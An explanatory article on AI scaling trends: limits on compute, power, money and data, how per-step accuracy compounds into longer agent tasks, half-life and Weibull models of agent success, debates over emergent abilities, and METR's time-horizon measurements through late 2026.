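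Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test data with the same tokenizer, so the two companies' results can be compared directly. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that others might need to report bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

Nobody knows the floor, or lowest possible loss, on this code either. If it were 0.4, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 29% of the reducible loss, but if it were 0.6, the same fall would have removed 48%. Pachocki argues that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. This is plausible, but he offers no independent measure of intelligence to test it against. His post also gives no compute figures alongside the losses, so outsiders can't use it to check whether returns are still diminishing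 at the old rate.

Pachocki published the numbers partly because he wants developers to agree on limits. Under his proposal, they would commit not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on loss would also cover algorithmic progress.

### Moore's law as a precedent

The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going for decades by hiring more researchers, which made its steady progress look like a law of nature from outside. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the transistor count had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

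A field can keep advancing for a long time while its research productivity falls, which is encouraging for AI in one way. But the chip industry did this with inputs that grew much more slowly than AI's. An 18-fold increase in researchers over four decades is about 7% a year. At fivefold a year, AI training compute grows 18-fold in less than 22 months. Researchers and computation are different inputs, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of difficulty, but an input growing fivefold a year will run into a shortage of something much sooner than one growing 7% a year.

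Moore's law is itself one of AI's inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk estimated the total computing capacity installed in the United States and found that it had doubled about every two years, almost entirely because computation got cheaper. The number of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years. They explain the gap with a production function, a formula economists use to relate inputs to output:

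*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

*Y* is research output, *K* is computing capacity, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is a measure of productivity. With an exponent of 0.2 on *K*, doubling computing capacity raises output by only 15%, so it takes five doublings of capacity to double output. Douglas and Verstyuk took 0.2 from the share of income that research organisations spend on things other than pay, rather than choosing it to fit the history of AI.

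This is a power law, so when capacity grows exponentially, output also grows exponentially, at a fifth of the rate, rather than linearly. The result reflects the field's activity more than the ability of its best systems, because a count of papers weights minor and major papers equally. An index they built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset grew much faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suspect part of the difference comes from AI's growing share of all computing. As a rough guide, the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia equaled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

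Spending on AI compute can grow faster than the economy for a while by taking a larger share of it. That share can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve and the economy expands.

### What could run out

Chips were already scarce in 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. To continue the old pattern of a hundredfold increase in compute per GPT generation, OpenAI would have needed a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have required at least 200,000 chips and probably more. The run would have used perhaps half of the company's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

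You considered it unrealistic to build a model a hundred times larger every two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold a year. He thought every three years might be feasible, which would require capacity to grow 4.6-fold a year. That is close to the fivefold rate in the first example, and Transformer still calls it ambitious.

Power and construction also limit how fast compute can grow. Training a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute in about the same time would take some 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Transformer's figures. Each draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use about 560 megawatts. Another hundredfold increase on the same hardware would take 56 gigawatts, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but companies would still have to find sites, connect them to the grid and build data centers.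 Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI that growth in compute will slow because lead times for these projects are getting longer.

Money also limits how long training budgets can keep growing. A budget that starts at $1 billion and triples every year reaches $243 billion after five years and $59 trillion after ten, which is about half of the world's current annual economic output. Investors can't pay for ten triplings, though they might pay for a few more if revenue rises to match.

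The supply of text grows far more slowly than compute. Under the recipe from Hoffmann's group, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. Developers can make models larger without adding text, but that wastes compute. Whitfill and colleagues saw signs of this in the Llama 3.1 family, whose models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were all trained on the same text. The time horizons of the larger models fell below the trend. When the researchers replaced each model's compute with the amount an efficient recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, the models' time horizons moved closer to a straight line.

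Reinforcement learning eases the shortage, because models generate their own text as they attempt problems. But it needs a way to check the answers, so Ord expects it to improve only some abilities. It suits mathematics and programming well, but a business strategy or a piece of historical writing is harder to check automatically.

### What a slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments:

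d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is experimental compute. With a larger β, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve, and with a larger λ, extra experiments help more. If *E* grows exponentially, *A* settles into exponential growth at λ/β times the rate of *E*. A slowdown in compute therefore slows progress both by making training runs smaller and by leaving fewer experiments from which to learn better methods.

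The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, so does the time horizon's. These rates are on a logarithmic scale, so halving the rate of fivefold growth gives 2.2-fold growth over the same period.

The researchers then used OpenAI's own spending projections, which the news site *The Information* reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. A system with a 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

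A slowdown in growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. Suppose growth halves three years from now. A milestone that was two years away is unaffected. One that was five years away now takes seven, because the last two years of progress take four, and one that was ten years away takes seventeen.

The evidence for the forecast is thin in places. Compute, spending and time horizons all grew roughly exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and any two quantities that grow exponentially form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic axes, whether or not one causes the other. Comparing models within a family is a better test because compute varies while the algorithms stay the same. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of measurements, and 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. But Whitfill and colleagues say this is consistent with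 their model but not decisive, partly because the relation appears to bend at the upper end. When they allowed for a bend, the forecast delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

The main model also leaves out human researchers, but including them makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The forecast would fail if AI systems took over much of the research and could improve algorithms without many more experiments, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption.

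Ord forecasts a slowdown from 2027 for different reasons. In the forum thread that he and Tremlett ran, he expected only "a bit of slowdown" in 2026. He thought companies could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and that they could afford another tenfold increase after that, judging by the size of GPT-4.5. He also expected new data centres and better engineering to help for a time. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, a cost that the measure largely excludes.

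Ord predicted, in reply to a reader of the same thread (Tremlett and Ord), that companies would return to pretraining once the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that this happened in 2026, and they fit less well with a slowdown that year. However, the figures measure only pretraining, and Ord distrusts the chart.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* expects "continued immense growth in capabilities" even if spending on AI stops growing as a share of the economy. It argues that algorithms would still improve threefold and hardware 1.4-fold each year, which together would multiply effective compute by 4.2 a year, or by ten every 1.6 years.

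This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate when compute slows, and Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They use a published estimate of 0.95 for the ratio λ/β at OpenAI. With that ratio, if compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency also grows only about 1.4-fold. Effective compute then grows 1.9-fold a year and takes 3.5 years to grow tenfold. Progress would continue, but at less than half the speed it would have if algorithms kept improving at the old rate. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether researchers need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms, and nobody has tested that well.

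### Falling prices when the frontier stalls

Better algorithms and chips also lower the cost of abilities that AI already has, and this would continue even if nobody trained a more capable model. If effective compute per dollar grows 4.2-fold a year, repeating a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $320,000 in four years. At the slower rate of 1.9-fold, it would cost about $7.7 million. Either way, many more organisations could afford it.

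The price of using a model also falls, but the headline figures can mislead. Companies usually quote a price per token, as Altman did, but the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens it takes. If the price per token falls tenfold while a newer model writes 30 times as many tokens, the job costs three times as much.

Ord has argued that the cost of the longest tasks AI agents can manage may be growing faster than the length of those tasks, though he calls his evidence weak and the trend noisy. His argument concerns the frontier, where each new system attempts something that earlier ones couldn't do. When last year's model already does a job well enough, a customer can look for a cheaper model of the same quality instead of paying for the expensive new one. The price of the most advanced work can therefore rise while the price of routine work falls.

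When models become cheaper to run, they also become more capable at a fixed budget, because customers can let them reason for longer or make more attempts. o1 gained 30 percentage points from ten times the inference compute, so if the price of computation fell tenfold, customers could get the same gain for the same money, with no further training. The effect is limited to problems where extra reasoning helps.

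## How small gains in accuracy lengthen the tasks AI can finish

An AI agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, and one mistake can make the whole job fail. Its error rate per step therefore matters more than it does on a test of short questions. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a chart of test scores, but it removes nine out of ten mistakes and, under simple assumptions, lets the agent finish jobs ten times as long.

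### The compounding formula

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make two assumptions. The model has the same chance *p* of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and it never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this equal to the required success rate *s* gives the length:

*p*ⁿ = *s*, so *n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

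| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the error rate *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so the task length at 50% success is about 0.693/*e*. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, for example, increases it from 69 steps to 138. The effect is large only when accuracy is high, since a model with 80% accuracy completes just three steps.

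Accuracy on each step can therefore show diminishing returns while the length of the tasks a model can finish keeps doubling. To finish tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps half the time, a model needs an accuracy of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% on each step. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2. Sinha and colleagues argue that people who judge progress by short questions may see a slowdown even while the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

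Returns to compute still diminish under this formula. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, the task length rises as the same power. On the mathematics test in OpenAI's o1 charts, errors halved with each tenfold increase in inference compute. If errors per step behaved that way, ten times the compute would double the length and a thousand times would multiply it by eight. If they fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the Hoffmann formula, each doubling of length would take about 91 times the compute. Whitfill's group estimates that each doubling of the time horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute.

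Task length grows exponentially with time, not with compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and the o1 exponent holds, the length would double about every 17 months. This growth would eventually stop if the error rate could not fall below some minimum. For example, if one step in a thousand fails however good the model is, perhaps because a tool breaks or an instruction is ambiguous, the task length at 50% success can never exceed 693 steps.

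### A running sum

To test how far models depart from the two assumptions, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish.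 The researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, so the first assumption was wrong for these models. The researchers considered two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but they did worse the more wrong answers it contained.

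Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Larger models handled long conversations better, but they were no better at handling their own errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the likely continuation. It may also have helped that the setup dropped their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they started each turn afresh. Removing the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason, which is consistent with the second explanation.

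In another test, the researchers put many words into a single turn and found the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude's to one in about 1,900. GPT-5's list was therefore five times as long because its accuracy per step was 99.99% rather than 99.95%, a gap too small for a test with a few hundred short questions to detect.

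These results are from 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. The task is also artificial, since a model can add up parts of the list separately and a spreadsheet can do the sum without error. METR doesn't count work as a long task if people could easily divide it among themselves. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

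In more realistic work, a mistake doesn't always undo earlier success. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks, including formal mathematics and speeding up code for graphics chips. Runs on one of its two benchmarks lasted 12 hours. Agents could test their work as they went, and each was scored on its best solution so far, so a mistake wasted time but couldn't lower the score.

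Between the fourth and the twelfth hour, or over the last 60% of the budget on the other benchmark, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100. The share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. Good early scores didn't guarantee later gains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at similar levels in formal mathematics, but their scores then diverged. When an agent can keep its best attempt, a longer run brings ordinary diminishing returns. The compounding formula applies instead to long tasks in which every step must succeed.

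### Half-lives

METR's tasks have no agreed number of steps, only an estimate of how long a skilled person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed treating each minute of human work as a step. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life *T*:

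success rate on a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent with an eight-hour horizon might not reliably finish two eight-hour jobs in a row.

The model also predicts every other horizon from the 50% one. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the data.

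In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's study, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 across models. Claude Opus 4.5, from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, noted that 27 minutes was no better than earlier models' 80% horizons.

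Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail. It adds a shape parameter κ to the half-life formula:

success rate = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the curve starts to fall sooner but later flattens out, as if an agent became less likely to fail once it got through the early part of a task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and a value of about 0.37 for people.

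This persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. A κ of 0.6 implies an 80% horizon 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the measured ratios. Opus 4.5 remains hard to explain. Its ratio of 0.09 would need a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of its κ was similar to those for other models. Ord suspected that the discrepancy was due to noise.

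The human data fit a half-life even less well. People completed about half of the tasks lasting 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the model predicts 0.4% for the 12-hour tasks. Ord's first paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of every 1.5 hours.

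### Why the 80% horizon is so short

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve, even if agents don't make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The failure rate within each task is constant. Across all tasks, the 50% horizon is 87 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.16 instead of the 0.32 that a single constant failure rate would give. The combined curve flattens because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

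METR's results do contain such a mixture. Its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that among tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

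Users therefore can't infer much about a particular two-hour task from an agent's 50% horizon of two hours. Some two-hour tasks are safe to delegate, and the agent will fail at others however often it tries. Users who know which are which can rely on the agent for longer work than its 80% horizon suggests. Without that knowledge, they have to check everything or give the agent only short tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't tell from the horizon curve alone whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Running each task more than once can help. If every task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. For a typical leading model, Zhao found that the task with the matching one-run success rate was only 1.3 to 1.4 times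 as long. That would fit a failure rate that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

The result is fragile, however. It disappears for the leading models in METR's newer data when the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed people doing. It also depends on the assumption that a long task is just more of the same work as a short one. The same pattern would appear if long tasks were harder for AI than expected from the time people take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes but rises steeply after that. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run agents on the same task at several lengths, as Sinha's group did with the running sum.

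Part of the gap between the two horizons also comes from METR's use of a logistic curve, which assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real agents occasionally do, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 80% horizon was then roughly a quarter of the 50% one, still below the 0.32 ratio expected from a constant failure rate.

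Estimates of the 80% horizon therefore vary widely. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) used a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but 48 seconds for a task picked at random, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. People who work with METR replied that its curve already includes the hard tasks, and Moss agreed. One of them, a statistician, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figures were low because many of the times for how long humans take on the tasks were guesses, which makes difficulty look more variable than it is.

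At higher reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. From Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Sudden success from smooth gains

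Many jobs need several skills at once, and the chances of getting each part right multiply, as they do for the steps in a long task. The table shows how often a model would complete a job if every part had the same, independent chance of success.

| Success on each part | Job with 5 parts | Job with 20 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
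| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A user with a 20-part job would see almost no progress over the first four rows. The next two rows would look like a breakthrough, even though the success rate on each part rose by less than before.

Uneven skills can make the change even sharper. Suppose fixing a software fault means reading a report, reproducing the fault, writing a correction and testing it. An agent that does three of these 99% of the time but reproduces the fault only 10% of the time will finish about 10% of jobs. If that one skill improves to 90%, the agent finishes 87% of jobs, while its average score across the four skills rises only from 77% to 97%.

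Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. That year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent and wrote that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

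Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused the jumps. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for an answer with four correct digits out of five. When they gave partial credit, arithmetic scores improved steadily instead of jumping. They added that a small test can make a low success rate look like zero, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually get none of a hundred questions right.

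Both groups could be right, because they described different quantities. Schaeffer's results are good evidence that a sudden jump in a score needn't reflect a sudden change inside the model. But someone who needs the correct total on an invoice can't use one that is only partly right, so the all-or-nothing score is what matters to them. Steady progress on the parts of a task can therefore suddenly change which jobs a model can do.

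Forecasting such a jump requires knowing the parts of the job and measuring success on each one. For a job with 20 parts, a record of finished jobs alone would show a long run of failures before the jump. For much real work, nobody has a reliable list of the parts or a way to score them separately.

### Repairs, unclear goals and cost

The second assumption, that agents never repair a mistake, is often false. Better checking can lengthen the tasks an agent can finish as much as making fewer mistakes in the first place. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then contain a lasting error, so it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 693 steps instead of 69. Catching 99 out of 100 errors would multiply the length by ten again.

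An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined transcripts of failed runs and found that agents had become much better at changing course instead of repeating failed actions. They still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. An agent negotiating a contract may not learn of an error for months, because it can't run tests after every change as a coding agent can.

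METR's tasks also have unusually clear goals. Each one comes with full instructions and a test that a computer can score, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and other people's judgement. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, so a longer horizon on well-defined tasks may not carry over to work where nobody can say exactly what counts as success. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software and research tasks.

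Trying again is another way to overcome failures, but it can take a lot of computation. *Agent economics* (2026), an estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Ord's original model. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a four-hour task about 6% of the time, so it needs 16 attempts on average. It needs two for a one-hour task and 256 for an eight-hour task. Each attempt at the eight-hour task is also eight times as long as an attempt at the one-hour task, so if every attempt runs to the end, the eight-hour task uses about a thousand times as much computation. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

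With Hamilton's curve and a κ of 0.6, the same agent would complete an eight-hour task 9% of the time instead of 0.4%, so it would need far fewer attempts to succeed. However, repeated attempts help only if failures are mostly bad luck, and GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon.

Knowing when to stop a run would save some computation. Zheng and colleagues developed a rule that ends a run when the predicted gains no longer justify computing further. On records of past runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other. The rule relied on frequent, trustworthy scores during the run, which few employers could supply for an open-ended job.

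## Whether measured progress is linear, exponential or levelling off

METR's time horizons double every few months, while Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen almost linearly since 2024, by about 15 points a year. Lewis pointed out that the two measures may show the same history on different scales.

### One history on two scales

Scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) rise with METR's time horizons, although they aren't measured in hours. In his November 2026 post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that each doubling of the 80% horizon went with an increase of about five ECI points among the models METR tested.

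Suppose that a model with a score of 150 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Under Naam's rule, a model with a score of 155 has a horizon of 30 minutes, one with 160 has an hour and one with 165 has two hours. The score rises by addition and the horizon by multiplication, so the logarithm of the horizon is linear in the index:

log₂(horizon) = ECI/5 + constant

A gain of 15 points a year on the index implies three doublings a year, or one every four months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate near 8 points a year. A Russian-language article on the technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that Epoch AI estimates a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's internal version of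 the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

| Period | ECI points a year | Doubling time implied by the rule | METR's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | 7.5 months | about 7 months (2019 to 2025) |
| Since late 2024 | 14 | 4.3 months | 3 to 4 months (since 2024) |
| Since August 2025, OpenAI's internal version | 16.4 | 3.7 months | about 3.6 months (November 2026 update) |

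The match isn't independent confirmation, because the five-point rule comes from the same models that METR tested. The rule also describes the 80% horizon, while METR's doubling times usually refer to the 50% horizon, although *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found a similar trend for both. Still, progress speeds up at about the same time on both charts, shown by a steeper straight line on one and a shorter doubling time on the other.

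A horizon that keeps doubling every seven months grows exponentially, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its growth accelerates on that scale only if the doubling time falls, as it did around 2024.

People disagree about whether progress sped up again in 2026. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it did, because the companies' unreleased models rule out an unchanged rate with a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He accepts that the public models alone could fit that pattern. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a METR study found the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

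### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four software engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement, so it used an expert's estimate.

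METR then gives an AI agent the same instructions and runs it several times on each task, while a program marks every run as a success or a failure. The time the agent takes doesn't count. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *α* is the model's ability and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. If *β* is 0.6, a model with an ability of 3.6 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and raising its ability to 4.2 doubles the horizon to 128 minutes.

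Each additional 0.6 of ability doubles the horizon, so if ability rises linearly over time, the horizon rises exponentially. The ECI is more like *α* than like the horizon. The ECI comes from item-response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same results.

METR uses release dates only to draw its chart, so its method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the results of 26 AIs in October 2026, call the growth "entirely empirical" and don't dispute it, but they question the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, the new model predicted held-out results better than METR's.

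Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 one of about 40, so most of the growth between them was below 30 minutes, where gains are easier. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumed. Measured by difficulty instead of hours, progress before o1 looks slower than on METR's chart and progress since o1 looks about the same, which makes the speed-up larger.

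### The series and its doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last column below gives the doubling time since the model in the row above.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
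| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, suggested that the seven-month doubling time might have shortened since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates were about four months. MIT Technology Review also gives about four months for the original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

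These differences in doubling time greatly change a forecast. A horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months would reach about 35 hours after three years, or roughly a working week. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 512 hours, about three months of full-time work. Doubling every 89 days would bring it to some 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years.

Part of the uncertainty comes from METR having few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that determined the leading models' horizons, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which developers were training their models to do anyway.

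The January revision enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR attributed the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random noise. Claude Opus 4.6 later solved some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite, which left METR with too few failures to determine how far the model's abilities extended.

METR's interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's horizon was exactly 3 hours, then the horizon doubled between the two models at a rate somewhere between once every eight months and once every six weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

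METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that it had to build much longer tasks, because most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. By May, Claude Mythos had reached 16 hours on METR's chart, and some observers said that the model had broken the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the suite had run out of hard tasks only for a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He also objected that the chart covers only software, and that Mythos was not far off trend on the broader ECI.

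### The update of November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that were more open-ended. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth a year, though they also describe capabilities in the title as "getting harder to measure".

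Results were much weaker where success depended on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports MIT Technology Review's explanation, which matches Ord's, that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers.

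The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the poor results. But the evaluation-design task doesn't show how fast the models' judgement is improving. Like other all-or-nothing scores, a count of useful designs can hide steady gains. METR would need to repeat the task with later models, or give partial credit, to see whether there is a trend.

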